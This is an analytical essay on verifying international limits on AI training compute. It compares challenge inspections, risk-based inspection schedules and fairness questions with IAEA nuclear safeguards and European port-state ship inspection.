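Random visits cover places the government has declared. In a challenge inspection, one party to an agreement asks inspectors to visit a particular place where it suspects a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members request surprise inspections of each other. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses that treaty as its model and proposes the same for facilities suspected of exceeding compute thresholds.

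Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a party would need credible information to request an inspection. That information could come from its own intelligence services or from a whistleblower. If the Executive Council approved the request by consensus, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. During that time, officials could watch the site and search the people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the requesting party would both have to approve the inspectors.

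A search at the gate would make it hard to remove a few thousand chips. It would do much less to protect evidence of what the chips had done, because 24 hours is plenty of time to erase logs. The 24 hours also start only after the council's decision, so the United States or China, as a council member, would probably learn of a request about its own territory before then.

The nuclear experience suggests that governments may seldom request challenge inspections. The IAEA has rarely used its power to request special inspections, and Roberts explains that member states see entry without their permission as an infringement of sovereignty. An accusation that proves wrong is also embarrassing. In the earlier example of a fairly good search, more than a third of alarms were false, so governments would have to accept in advance that many challenge inspections would find nothing. A yearly limit on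 each party's requests would discourage harassment, but the parties would have to agree on it.

### What the inspected side gives away

In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on how many on-site inspections to allow each year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests. Nikita Khrushchev offered three, but Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have needed to visit suspicious sites. They could also have used the visits to spy.

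Daley recounts the dispute in an August 2026 War on the Rocks article on verifying limits on AI. He argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government should accept. If, for illustration, there were 50 ambiguous tremors a year and one was a secret test, three random inspections would have had a 6% chance of finding it, and seven a 14% chance. Seismologists could have improved those chances by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but neither three nor seven inspections would have ruled out cheating. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests.

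AI inspections would expose different secrets. To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, a verifier might ask how many chips were used, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were running. Daley points out that the verifier could then learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing capacity, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. It might also learn how a leading company trains its models. The problem is worst where lawful and forbidden work happen in the same building. Missile silos are easy to distinguish from civilian industry, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI cluster falls between the two, because inspectors can see it easily but would struggle to tell what it is being used for.

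Daley's main claim is that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. Better software for analysing a data centre's records might detect more violations, but it could also reveal more secrets from the same records. The host might respond by releasing less, leaving more uncertainty that domestic opponents of the agreement could use to demand further access. Even data that seems harmless today might reveal secrets later, when analysed with more capable AI. The argument is plausible but largely theoretical, since no AI inspection regime exists in which to observe the cycle.

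Companies may resist as strongly as governments. Belfield recalls that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. He would therefore inspect only the largest clusters and design the inspections to protect commercial information. This would expose fewer companies, but it would give a violator good reason to use a cluster just below the cut-off. The verifier would need a cheaper check on those sites, such as metering.

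### Checking without seeing everything

The technical replies are meant to show the verifier whether the host is complying without revealing the underlying information. Daley calls this "filterability", meaning that the host should be able to separate evidence of compliance from its other secrets and confirm what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. He considers it conjecture that anyone can yet do this against another state.

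Shavit's design might let inspectors check a training run without reading the data or taking the model. Inspectors would receive hashes of the records saved by the chips, and the developer would keep the training data and intermediate copies of the model. The two sides would then securely repeat parts of the training to confirm that it produced the recorded results. Shavit presents this as a high-level design with several unsolved problems, and many chips already sold lack the security features it needs.

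Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse would put more of the checking inside the hardware. A secure processor would monitor the information going to and from each chip and block forbidden work immediately, without sending details to a regulator. It would disable the chip if somebody tampered with it, and changes to the rules would need the consent of an agreed group of parties. If it worked, the interval between visits would matter much less, because the chips would block forbidden runs from starting. However, Baker and colleagues expect that, for now, a determined state could defeat built-in devices. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing anything else, could protect secrets even better, but they still require too much computation for most AI work.

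Governments have accepted some exposure when they received the same access in return. Shavit notes that Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles under the START treaties in exchange for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits. Random selection also helps protect secrets, because inspectors see only a sample. MIRI's draft lets the host approve individual inspectors, which would help the host exclude suspected spies, but it could also use this power to keep out the best experts.

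These methods suit declared sites, where the two sides can agree on equipment and install it beforehand. An undeclared data centre would have no such equipment, so inspectors would have to go inside. Under managed access, the host could cover screens and unrelated machinery while inspectors checked the building for racks of AI chips. Governments would be most reluctant to allow this at military and intelligence sites. But if the agreement exempted those sites, a violator could put its chips there with no risk of inspection, however the verifier divided its 60 days.

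## Inspecting less where the record is good

A schedule built from routes and detection targets depends on what a country could do, but inspectors can also consider how it has behaved. Under record-based variation, they inspect an actor less when its past compliance and its own controls are good, and more when they are poor.

"Performance" can refer to the work of the inspectors or the conduct of those they inspect. The IAEA's performance targets concern how well its inspectors detect cheating, while ship inspectors rate shipping companies' performance by how well they have kept the rules. The two are easy to confuse because good conduct and poor inspection can both give a company a clean record.

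### The six factors

The IAEA adjusts its work according to six "state-specific factors". It says that the list is exhaustive and that it assesses each factor using facts, without political considerations.

| Factor | What it can change |
|---|---|
| Type of safeguards agreement, and the conclusion the agency has drawn | The objectives and the measures inspectors may use |
| Nuclear facilities and technical capabilities | The routes on the map and their priority |
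| Quality of the national or regional accounting system | Whether inspectors can share inspections and equipment, or use national data |
| Whether particular measures are workable in the state | Whether inspectors use remote monitoring and unannounced visits or need an alternative |
| Cooperation, such as prompt reports, visas and access | The focus, frequency and thoroughness of inspections |
| The agency's past experience in the state | The choice of measures, how often inspectors use them and how they evaluate the results |

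Several of these factors have little to do with good conduct. The agency's experience in a state, for example, includes unresolved anomalies, but also power cuts and murky water in a spent-fuel pond.

In *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, Cooley and Moran examine a state's accounting system, its cooperation and past experience in detail. They work at the Y-12 National Security Complex, a US nuclear weapons site. They don't expect these factors to change the routes, the objectives or the performance targets. Inspectors can reach the same target with less work if a state cooperates well, but have to examine more records, take more measurements or stay longer if it cooperates badly.

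The broader conclusion has a stronger effect because it can lower the target itself. In Cooley and Moran's example, the agency might accept a lower probability of detecting diverted spent fuel, or a longer delay before detecting it.

### Why there is no single score

Cooley and Moran considered measuring the factors numerically and decided that the general characteristics of a state "cannot be meaningfully quantified". They thought indicators could work for some narrower elements. For inspector access they list 13, including whether inspectors can travel to a site without delay and whether they can take their notes away. They grade each on a four-level scale:

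1. The practice is good enough to recommend to other states.
2. The practice allows effective and efficient inspection.
3. The practice makes inspection less efficient.
4. The practice makes inspection less effective.

They reject combining the grades into a score for the whole state. The items differ in importance, the right weights would vary with each state's nuclear industry, and any ranking would cause immediate controversy. An average can also hide the most important grade. If a state earned a 2 on twelve items and a 4 for refusing access to a suspicious building, its average would be about 2.2, close to that of a state with no problems.

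A low grade doesn't show why a state is cooperating badly. Its nuclear authority may lack staff, money or legal powers, or the government may be unwilling to help. Cooley and Moran propose that the agency first work with the state, often by training its officials, and do extra verification in the meantime where necessary. If the state refused to improve, the director general could inform the board.

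### What the broader conclusion has saved

In 2014 the IAEA compared its spending on different groups of states. The 53 states under integrated safeguards, all of which had the broader conclusion, held 75% of the nuclear material under safeguards but accounted for about half of the safeguards budget. Another 54 states had an additional protocol but not yet the broader conclusion. They held about 2% of the material and accounted for about 8% of the budget. The 55 states with only a comprehensive agreement also held 2% of the material but accounted for more than 20% of the budget.

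For each percentage point of material, the agency was therefore spending about 15 times as much on the last group as on the first. The IAEA presents these figures as evidence that state-level approaches improved efficiency. The approaches probably did save effort, but the comparison exaggerates how much. Every state needs its own evaluation, even if it has little material, and a large store of spent fuel may cost less per tonne to check than a small enrichment plant. Comparing the same states before and after the broader conclusion would provide better evidence.

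Whatever the agency concludes about a state, it still checks nuclear material accounts in the field and follows up anomalies. The field checks remain the core of safeguards.

### The published rule for ships

Ship inspectors vary their work according to a public rule. Under the 1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), maritime authorities in Europe and Canada inspect foreign ships in their ports. They carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and detained ships 688 times, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

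The Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile* sets out the points that make a ship high-risk:

- 2 points for a tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship
- 1 point for a ship more than 12 years old
- 1 or 2 points for a flag state on the black list, depending on how bad its record is
- 1 point if the organisation that certifies the ship performs poorly
- 2 points if the shipping company performs poorly
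- 1 point if authorities have detained the ship at least twice in the past 36 months

A ship is high-risk if it reaches five points. Its type and age add at most three, so it can reach five only if the ship, its company, its certifier or its flag state has a poor record.

A ship must meet every condition on a separate list to qualify as low-risk. Its flag state must be on the white list and have undergone an IMO audit, and its company and certifier must both have high ratings. Inspectors must also have visited it at least once in the past 36 months and found no more than five defects on any visit, so a ship loses its low-risk status if it goes more than 36 months without an inspection.

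The Paris MoU's *Selection scheme* gives the intervals:

| Category | Time from the last inspection to the next periodic one |
|---|---:|
| High risk | 5–6 months |
| Standard risk | 10–12 months |
| Low risk | 24–36 months |

A high-risk ship is thus due for four to seven times as many periodic inspections as a low-risk one. Certain serious events, called overriding factors, require an extra inspection whatever the ship's record. Authorities may also inspect before the interval ends, according to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Inspection intervals*.

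A computer recalculates every ship's category each night. According to the Paris MoU's *Ship Risk Profile*, a bad inspection on one ship can immediately affect others run by the same company. The UK P&I Club's *New Inspection Regime* (2010) explains that the company's rating compares its fleet's defects and detentions over 36 months with the average for all inspected ships. If every company became equally careless, the average would worsen too, so their ratings might not change.

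The lists of flag states also have limits. Panama is on the white list although authorities detained its ships in 5.9% of inspections from 2023 to 2025, well above the 2025 average of 4.2% for all flags. Kuwait had no detentions in 26 inspections, but a flag needs at least 30 inspections in three years to appear on any list, so Kuwaiti ships can't qualify as low-risk, however well their owners run them.

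An owner can work out a ship's category with a calculator on the Paris MoU's website. Bytchkov and Cooley say it is unclear how the IAEA assesses its factors and uses them for an individual state, and that critics have questioned whether some of them are objective.

An AI verifier could publish its categories in the same way, but it should keep the dates of visits secret. A shipowner who expects an inspection may repair the lifeboats, which is what the inspectors want, but a data centre operator who expects one could pause a forbidden training run.

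### Illustrative indicators for AI

The indicators in this table are invented, as are the examples that follow.

| Indicator | Possible measure | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the chip registry | Share of randomly chosen chips whose serial numbers and locations match the register | Chips that nobody registered are not in the sample |
| Late or corrected declarations | Days late, and errors that inspectors found first | Counting voluntary corrections against a company would encourage it to hide mistakes |
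| Independence of the national regulator | Whether it has refused a licence, can inspect state-run sites and controls its own budget | A regulator may have powers that it never dares to use |
| Results of past audits | Breaches found, alongside how thoroughly auditors looked | Easy audits produce clean records |

The regulator's independence would be the hardest to grade, because Cooley and Moran doubted that anyone could quantify general characteristics of this kind. A verifier could instead record the answers to specific questions without turning them into a number.

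Inspectors could also combine the records of countries and companies as the ship system does. A data centre would correspond to a ship, an AI company to a shipping company, an outside auditor to the certifying organisation and a national regulator to the flag state. If inspectors found false serial numbers at one data centre, they could immediately start visiting the company's other sites more often. A careful company under a weak regulator would stay in the standard category, just as a well-run ship can't be rated low-risk if its flag state performs badly.

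Suppose a country has 50 data centres belonging to three companies. Inspectors begin by visiting each site at random, every 13 days on average, which meets the earlier target of a 90% chance of catching a prohibited run within 30 days. Two of the companies, which own 40 of the sites, keep accurate registers and let the verifier install power meters that have a 70% chance of revealing such a run within the 30 days. Visits to those sites then need to catch only two-thirds of the runs that the meters miss, so inspectors can come every 27 days on average and still meet the target. The third company has failed an audit, so its ten sites stay on the 13-day schedule. The total falls from about 1,400 visits a year to about 820.

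The verifier doesn't need to trust the two companies to make this saving, provided they can't fool the meters and the meters' misses are unrelated to when inspectors come. Cooley and Moran similarly say inspectors can drop some checks if a state's voluntary openness achieves the same objective. If the verifier had instead used no meters and doubled the interval to 26 days as a reward for clean audits, its chance of catching a run within 30 days would have fallen to 68%.

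A national regulator is freer to reward a company's good record than an international verifier, which must also consider that the government may be helping the company cheat. Cooley and Moran say inspectors must assume that a state's nuclear authority would be complicit in any diversion by the state. They add that the IAEA has not worked out how to use these authorities' records to save effort without becoming less effective. Joint inspections are safer because the international inspectors can share the cost and still reach their own findings.

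### A good record built to be exploited

Lighter inspection gives countries and companies a reason to behave well. Each visit takes up their time and may expose secrets, so fewer visits are a reward. The verifier can also send the spare inspectors to places that worry it more. But a government that plans to cheat later has the same reason to behave well now.

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a country intends to break the agreement, split evenly between cheating from the start and complying until inspections become lighter. Each audit has a 50% chance of catching a country that is already cheating, but no chance of catching one that is waiting, because it has done nothing wrong yet. After four clean audits, the verifier's estimate falls from 10% to 5.6%, nearly all of it from the chance that the country is waiting, and no number of further clean audits would bring it down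 to 5%.

The reward of fewer inspections could then give a country the opportunity to cheat. Random visits every 13 days on average have an 89% chance of catching a 29-day run on 10,000 chips. If four clean audits stretch the average interval to 91 days, the chance falls to 27%. The Jülich formula requires a 50% chance to deter cheating on the shortest route with a penalty of 1, so the original schedule would have deterred the country but the reduced one would not.

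A government that waits for lighter inspection before cheating goes without the forbidden model for years, while its rivals may improve their detection methods. Once it has earned lighter inspection, it could also lose it if a minor breach is discovered. These drawbacks might deter a company that wants a slightly better product, but they would matter much less to a government that expected one successful training run to give it a lasting military advantage.

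### How quickly a record goes out of date

Inspectors can use a ship's 36-month history because ships change slowly. If training methods and computing capacity keep improving at the rates used earlier, a country's effective capacity grows about 420-fold in 36 months. A model that took the country a year to train at the start would take less than a day at the end. The country's early audits would show that it kept the rules when breaking them was far harder.

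An AI record should therefore expire sooner, perhaps after six months. The verifier could also return a company to the standard category when it doubled its computing capacity or was sold, and do the same for a country when a new government came to power. Most leading companies expand so fast that they would seldom stay in the lightest category for long. That would reduce the savings, but past conduct is also the least reliable guide to how those companies will behave.

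The rule would need frequent revision, and revisions have been slow in the shipping regime. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2009/16/EC* (2024) acknowledges that officials devised the ship risk profile before 2009 with different priorities, and calls for more weight on environmental performance. The Paris MoU adopted a new method for rating flag states in 2019 and plans to start using it in July 2027, and AI developers could change their training methods many times in eight years.

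The directive lets the European Commission update the list of conventions that inspectors enforce without rewriting the whole law. An AI agreement could similarly let a technical body revise the indicators, though governments would want a say in changes that brought more inspectors to their territory.

### A minimum that no record can lower

To guard against a patient cheat, the verifier could set a minimum number of visits to each site based on what the site can do. This table applies the Jülich formula to the shortest route. Cutting the penalty from 1 to 0.25 raises the required chance of detection on that route from 50% to 80%.

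| Chips at the site | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Longest average interval if the penalty is 1 | Longest average interval if the penalty is 0.25 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3,200 | 90 days | 130 days | 56 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 42 days | 18 days |
| 50,000 | 5.8 days | 8 days | 4 days |

These figures assume that visits are random, that inspectors recognise any forbidden run they see and that the site has no other monitoring. Inspectors would visit a company with 50,000 chips in one place about once a week, even if it had a perfect record and faced severe penalties for cheating. Reliable meters could lengthen the interval in a way that clean audits alone could not.

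The minimum would also help the verifier find out whether its categories work. The Paris MoU's detention rate rose from 3.0% in 2019 to 4.2% in 2025, and its leaders see this as a possible sign of falling standards. But inspectors choose ships partly by risk, so the rate also depends on that choice. To learn how often sites with good records break the rules, an AI verifier would have to visit some of them at random.

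If 30 random visits to these sites all came back clean, that would be good evidence that breaches were uncommon, but it wouldn't rule them out. If 10% of the sites were in breach, all 30 visits would come back clean only 4% of the time, assuming inspectors find any breach at a site they visit. If 2% were in breach, all 30 would come back clean 55% of the time.

A good record at declared sites should not reduce the search for undeclared ones. The IAEA's lighter checks on spent fuel make sense only while the agency keeps looking for a hidden reprocessing plant. The Paris MoU's risk-based system does not cover ships that pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at a port. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports that a growing number of ships operate with fraudulent registrations and certificates. An AI company with a clean record could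 likewise run another data centre under a different name.

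## Whether unequal inspection can be fair

Inspectors who plan around routes, detection targets and past records will visit some countries and companies much more often than others. Several governments have objected to this at the IAEA since 2012. They feared that agency officials would decide which countries deserved more suspicion, and that nobody outside the agency could check the reasons. Inspectors of AI would probably face the same complaints, and the IAEA's answers would address only some of them.

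### The dispute at the IAEA

According to Mayhew, the agency had used the term "state-level concept" for eight years before anyone on its board seriously challenged it. In 2012 Russia's delegation accused the Secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, of making decisions about safeguards "behind closed doors". Critics said the staff had no clear mandate for the change. Some suspected the concept was a "back door" for using the additional protocol's powers in states that had never accepted the protocol. The staff weakened their own case when one senior official told the board that the state-level concept differed from integrated safeguards and another said the two were the same.

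In its 2014 supplement, the IAEA replied that the concept gave neither states nor the agency any new rights or duties. Inspectors could change how often and how thoroughly they used a measure, but only within the limits of the state's existing agreement and after consulting the state. The General Conference included the assurance about rights and duties in its resolution that year. Mayhew thinks such a technical change never needed the board's approval, and points out that member states had encouraged it in resolutions since the early 2000s. This is a reasonable legal answer, but many diplomats learned about the internal procedures only after staff had begun using them.

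Critics also feared that rivals' intelligence services would influence inspections. In June 2011 the board found Syria in breach of its agreement, relying largely on American intelligence. Three years later Grigory Berdennikov, Russia's representative on the board, complained that the agency expected states to "simply trust the Secretariat's choice of information".

The IAEA answered that it checked such information critically, had found some of it not credible, and always raised it first with the state concerned. Mayhew adds that when the United States used falsified information to justify invading Iraq, the agency quickly concluded that the information was not authentic.

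The agency also stressed how little of its information came from third parties. Each year it received about 700,000 entries in states' accounting reports, compared with about 150 reports of refused purchases. But these counts are a poor measure of influence, since a single tip can send inspectors to a building that no accounting report mentions. The proportion also varies by country, so the average could hide much heavier reliance on outsiders in some states. If a state has little nuclear material and no additional protocol, the agency learns little from the state or from inspections, so it also relies on other countries' export reports and public sources.

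The longest-running argument is over subjective judgement. In 2013 the IAEA said that it did not use its six state-specific factors to rate or grade states, but several governments doubted that anyone could measure a factor such as cooperation objectively. The agency pointed to facts such as when a state's reports arrive. Mayhew notes that time stamps can settle such questions, but concedes that the agency's past experience in a state is harder to quantify.

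Even an accurate measurement can seem unfair. Some states argued that judging national accounting systems would count against developing countries, which were least likely to have advanced ones. Mayhew replies that this factor sets no minimum standard and that the agency helps states improve their systems. But he accepts that if a weak system required more inspection than the agency could carry out in a year, the agency might in theory be unable to reach its broader conclusion about that state. Libya lost that conclusion because inspectors could not reach every site during the civil war, which was a technically sound reason but not evidence of cheating.

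Staff held six technical meetings with member states in the first seven months of 2014, and some of the most vocal critics received the supplement well, but the dispute continued. Hibbs (2012), in *The Plan for IAEA Safeguards*, had urged the concept's supporters to resolve Russia's concerns. Hibbs (2014), in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest*, wrote that Russia had questioned the concept more assertively since 2012.

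NTI's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020) came out of a two-year project with Russian and American experts. The organisers found more agreement than they had expected, and former IAEA staff from both countries often agreed with each other but not with former government officials. Participants still worried that subjective criteria could shape a state's inspections. In 2022 the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, published Savva Nikulin's study of the risk that safeguards would become politicised. In *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, Gevorgyan (2026) asked Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, how the agency could keep its approach objective across different states.

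### Three meanings of equal treatment

Equal treatment can mean the same number of visits to each country, the same method for planning the visits, or the same chance of catching a violation. Suppose country A has 10 data centres, country B has 200, and each has one violation. Inspectors choose sites at random, visit each site at most once and always recognise a violation.

| What is equal | Visits to A | Visits to B | Chance of detection in A | Chance of detection in B |
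|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of visits | 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5% |
| Chance of detection | 5 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Method | 5 | 50 | 50% | 25% |

In the last row, inspectors apply the same published rule to both countries. They visit half of a country's sites, or a quarter if the country has a good record, and only B has earned the reduction. Under this rule, the two countries receive different numbers of visits and face different chances of detection.

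The IAEA's practice resembles that row. The agency said in 2013 that its yearly plan for a state with only a comprehensive agreement covers every technical objective on every plausible pathway. Once the agency has drawn the broader conclusion for a state, the plan covers only selected objectives on selected pathways.

A government and a company may also disagree about whether a schedule is fair. When the chance of detection is equal, B's government receives 20 times as many visits as A's, but every data centre in either country has a one-in-two chance of a visit. When each country gets five visits, a data centre in A is 20 times as likely to be visited as a competitor's in B.

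The conflict is this sharp because each country has exactly one breach. If breaches were as common in B as in A, B would have 20, and five visits would have a 41% chance of finding at least one. Equal numbers of visits might be fair enough for a rule that matters only if many people break it. A compute limit is different, because one forbidden training run anywhere could defeat its purpose.

When a verifier can make few visits, giving countries equal chances of detection can conflict with finding as many breaches as possible. With 21 visits, it could give both countries a 10% chance of detection by making one visit in A and 20 in B. If it visited all ten sites in A and made the other 11 visits in B, the chance would be 100% in A and 5.5% in B. It would then find about five times as many breaches on average, because a small country takes few visits to check thoroughly. If governments judged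 the verifier by the number of breaches it found, it would have a reason to neglect large countries.

For declared sites, the best standard is that every country faces the same chance of being caught if it cheats by the most attractive routes, because other governments need the same reassurance about country B as about country A. The verifier can't promise this for undeclared sites, since nobody has measured how often searches for them succeed. But it can promise to use the same sources for every country, review them equally often and follow up leads by the same rules.

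### Who would receive the inspectors

AI compute is so concentrated that even a neutral inspection method would put most visits in one country. Under the minimum schedule described earlier, visits rise in proportion to the number of chips at a site. If the chips at inspected sites were divided among countries in line with Epoch AI's rough national shares of compute, about 720 of every 1,000 visits would be in the United States, 100 in China and 180 in the rest of the world.

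American officials might call this discrimination, although the rule never mentions their country. Officials elsewhere could reply that each chip receives the same attention, and that visiting every country equally often would mean checking American chips far less thoroughly than anyone else's.

The United States might also benefit most from the arrangement. An agreement would reassure other countries about American training, which they have the most reason to worry about, and American companies might keep their access to foreign markets in return. But those companies would expose more of their secrets than their competitors would, and governments could not share that exposure the way they could share the verifier's costs.

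### Exemptions for leading states

The countries with the most dangerous nuclear programmes accept the least inspection. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons recognises only countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states. Under their voluntary agreements, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks only material in facilities that it selects from a list the state has offered. The inspections are meant to detect any withdrawal of that material without permission, and the agreement does not cover the rest of the state's nuclear work.

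In 2014 the IAEA promised consistent and non-discriminatory treatment for states "with the same type of safeguards agreement". The promise requires equal treatment of Germany and Japan, for example, but not of Germany and France, which have different types of agreement. An agency can fully keep such a promise without changing the most unequal part of the system, which is the difference between types of agreement.

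Leading AI states might demand something similar. If the United States and China were both exempt, the inspected countries would hold about 18% of the world's compute, on Epoch AI's estimate. If a forbidden run was equally likely to use any chip in the world, inspectors would find it only about 18% of the time, even if they never missed one where they were allowed to look. The true figure would probably be lower, because the exempt countries would have the most companies capable of such a run.

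The nuclear treaty exempted countries that had already built the bomb. In exchange, other countries received promises of help with civil nuclear technology and of negotiations on disarmament. A ban on training more powerful models would be meant to prevent something nobody had yet done, and an exemption would excuse the states most likely to do it first. The other members would have little reason to accept that, even in exchange for chips or access to models.

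A narrower exemption could do almost as much damage. Governments would probably want to keep military data centres closed to inspectors, and both the EU's AI Act and the proposed International AI Organization leave out military systems. The verifier could count the chips that entered an exempt site and cap the total. But 20,000 chips could pass 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks, so a cap low enough to protect the limit might be too low for the armed forces.

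The inspection procedure could also favor leading states. MIRI's draft is much stricter than a voluntary agreement, but if the United States and China could each block a challenge inspection on its own territory, they would have a protection that other members lacked.

### Large, foreign and open developers

Fairness between countries doesn't guarantee fairness between the companies in them. Suppose preparing for a visit costs $200,000. A company with annual revenue of $20 million would spend 1% of it on each visit, while a company with $20 billion would spend 0.001%. A compute threshold spares most small developers this cost. If companies with more chips also get more visits, the larger company pays more in total, which narrows the gap somewhat.

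The burden on small developers could return if developers learn to train capable models with less compute and governments lower the threshold to keep up. Many small developers also rent their chips, so a verifier would check them through their cloud provider's records. The largest providers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also develop AI models, so a small company might have to explain a training run to a competitor. The developer should be able to send sensitive details directly to the verifier, while the provider confirms only how many chips the developer rented and for how long.

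Lighter inspection for companies with good records would favour established companies, because a new company has no record. Inspectors can defend this by saying that they know less about the new company. They could reduce the disadvantage by rewarding controls that any company can adopt at once, such as power meters that the verifier has tested. A new company would then have to pay for the equipment, but it wouldn't have to wait several years for its record to count.

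Foreign ownership is harder to handle, because it can be technically relevant or an excuse for political suspicion. Suppose two data centres in the same country have 10,000 chips each, and a company from a rival country owns one of them. Both could complete the same forbidden run in 29 days, so both should get the same minimum number of visits. If the foreign company sent finished models to a country outside the agreement, inspectors would have a good reason to record what left its data centre. They should do the same at the domestic company's data centre if that company had a similar connection.

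A national regulator might inspect foreign firms closely and treat domestic ones as partners, especially if the government wanted a domestic company to lead. An international body that audits the regulator could compare how often the regulator visits sites with similar numbers of chips, and ask for an explanation if foreign-owned sites received more visits.

Open-weight developers publish their models' trained parameters for anyone to download. This helps inspectors somewhat, because they can test the finished model without asking for access. But it also gives every other developer a starting point for further training, which made every route in the illustrative map easier.

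An open developer can therefore obey the compute limit and still create work for inspectors in every country. Inspecting that developer more often would not reveal what other people did with its model. If governments consider publication dangerous, they should write and justify a separate rule on which models developers may publish. Using extra inspections to discourage publication would punish a lawful choice without detecting any violation.

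### What the remedies would fix

Governments can reduce these problems without giving every country the same number of visits. Each remedy in the table addresses a particular objection but leaves something unresolved.

| Remedy | Objection it meets | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A published list of technical factors | Officials can take political considerations into account | Disputes over how to measure and weigh the factors |
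| One method for all | Similar countries receive different treatment | Unequal burdens, and any bias in the method itself |
| Random selection of sites | Officials can target a country or company | Visits that follow a specific suspicion |
| Review of outside intelligence | Rivals can invent evidence | Rivals can choose whom to report |
| Reasons for decisions | Nobody can see why inspections increased | Full reasons may expose sources or methods |
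| Right of appeal | Nobody can correct a mistake | Delay, and disagreement over who should judge |

None of these would answer the complaint about a missing mandate. Governments have to answer it in the agreement, by saying how far inspectors may vary their work and who can change the rules. The nuclear model agreement already let the IAEA consider a state's fuel cycle and the effectiveness of its accounting system when planning inspections, but Mayhew points out that hardly anyone paid attention to the fuel cycle provision until the 1990s. An AI agreement should therefore include worked examples, so that governments know before they sign how the rules would apply to them.

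A list of technical factors would help only if outsiders could see how the verifier used it. NTI's participants wanted measurable performance targets to determine how often and how thoroughly the agency inspects each state. If the targets were published, a government that received more visits than its neighbour could at least ask whether it had more chips, a weaker register or fewer working meters.

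An auditor could test whether analysts applied one method to every country. For example, the auditor could remove the country's name from a file, give the file to two groups, and have each plan the inspections separately. If their plans differed greatly, the method would depend too much on who used it. If a plan changed when the auditor restored the name, the analysts would have to explain why. The test would work better for small countries, since any analyst would recognise a country with 72% of the world's compute.

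Random selection is easier to check. The verifier could publish each site's chance of selection and use a draw that both sides can verify afterwards. Suppose a country's sites make up 10% of the draw and it receives 18 of the first 100 visits. An honest draw would give it 18 or more only about 1% of the time, so the country would have good grounds for an investigation. Inspectors would still need to follow up specific suspicions, and they should record those visits separately so nobody could pass off a targeted visit as a random one.

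Reviewing intelligence is the remedy most likely to disappoint, because governments may report only on their rivals. NTI's participants suggested a standard procedure for receiving information from governments, which would help the verifier reject forged documents but wouldn't make their reporting less selective. Suppose two countries are equally likely to have a secret data centre, but foreign intelligence services would notice and report one 60% of the time in the first country and only 10% of the time in the second. Even if the verifier checked every tip and acted only on true ones, it would be six times as likely to expose a secret data centre in the first country. To correct this, it would have to spend more of its own search effort on the countries that other governments watch least.

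The need for secrecy makes it harder for a verifier to explain its suspicions. Telling a government exactly which satellite image or employee raised suspicion might help it hide the next site. The verifier could instead give the government a short explanation, such as that chip purchases don't match declared stock, and show the full file to an independent reviewer.

The IAEA already reviews each state evaluation several times, but its own staff do the reviews. NTI's participants suggested appointing a "safeguards auditor" and reviving a classified technical report that the agency once prepared for member states. An auditor with access to every file could tell governments whether the agency had followed its method, without revealing how the agency detected anything. But the members would have to agree on an auditor, which could be difficult if Washington and Beijing each wanted a veto.

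A visit should go ahead before any appeal against it is heard, because 10,000 chips could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP during a 30-day delay. If the appeal succeeded, the verifier could delete what it had collected, correct the country's or company's record and pay compensation. But inspectors would still remember any trade secrets they had seen, so managed access during the visit would matter more than any later remedy.

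### Whether pathway analysis can be fair

Defenders of pathway analysis point out that it is based on a country's capabilities rather than its intentions. Under its old criteria, the IAEA assumed that any state might have everything needed to make a nuclear explosive, so inspectors did much the same work at a given type of facility in every country, including countries with no way to use the material. This treated all countries with equal suspicion but wasted effort on routes that hardly existed.

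Pathway analysis also gives a government some control over how many inspections it faces. It can close a route by scrapping old chips or putting its data centres behind monitored gates, and should then be inspected less. These steps wouldn't reduce inspections based on distrust of its alliances or ideology. Giving every country the same number of visits would hardly be neutral, since it would leave large countries almost unchecked.

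Opponents can reply that every step depends on the analysts' opinions, from the difficulty grades to the time estimates, and that these opinions may share a bias. Even accurate facts may reflect rivals' political decisions. The United States restricts the chips that Chinese companies can buy, so China has strong reasons to make its own, and smugglers have a large market there. An analyst would correctly add domestic production and smuggling to China's map. Those routes would look less important in the United States, where companies can buy the same chips legally. Chinese officials could fairly complain that American policy had helped create the evidence against them.

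The analyst has to include those routes on the map because somebody could use them. But the agreement could let verified Chinese buyers purchase more chips legally, which would weaken the market for smuggled chips and answer part of the complaint. American officials who see the restrictions as a separate security measure would probably object.

Some of the disagreement depends on facts that governments could check. If two countries with the same chips, sites and controls received similar inspections, and an outside auditor could confirm it, opponents would have less reason to suspect favouritism. If the inspection plans stayed secret and only the inspectorate reviewed them, defenders would be asking for trust that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. It matters just as much whether the rules also bind the strongest states. A rule that the United States and China imposed on others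 while exempting themselves would be unfair however carefully analysts applied it.

Governments would have to negotiate whether capability alone can justify a heavier burden, because better evidence would not settle the question. Defenders would compare country B to a large chemical plant, which should expect more safety inspections than a corner shop because an accident there could do more harm. Opponents would say that B has broken no rule and that its 100 visits would expose far more secrets than A's five. B might accept the 100 visits if the other members helped pay for them, their own data centres faced the same chance of detection, and B's companies gained secure access to chips.
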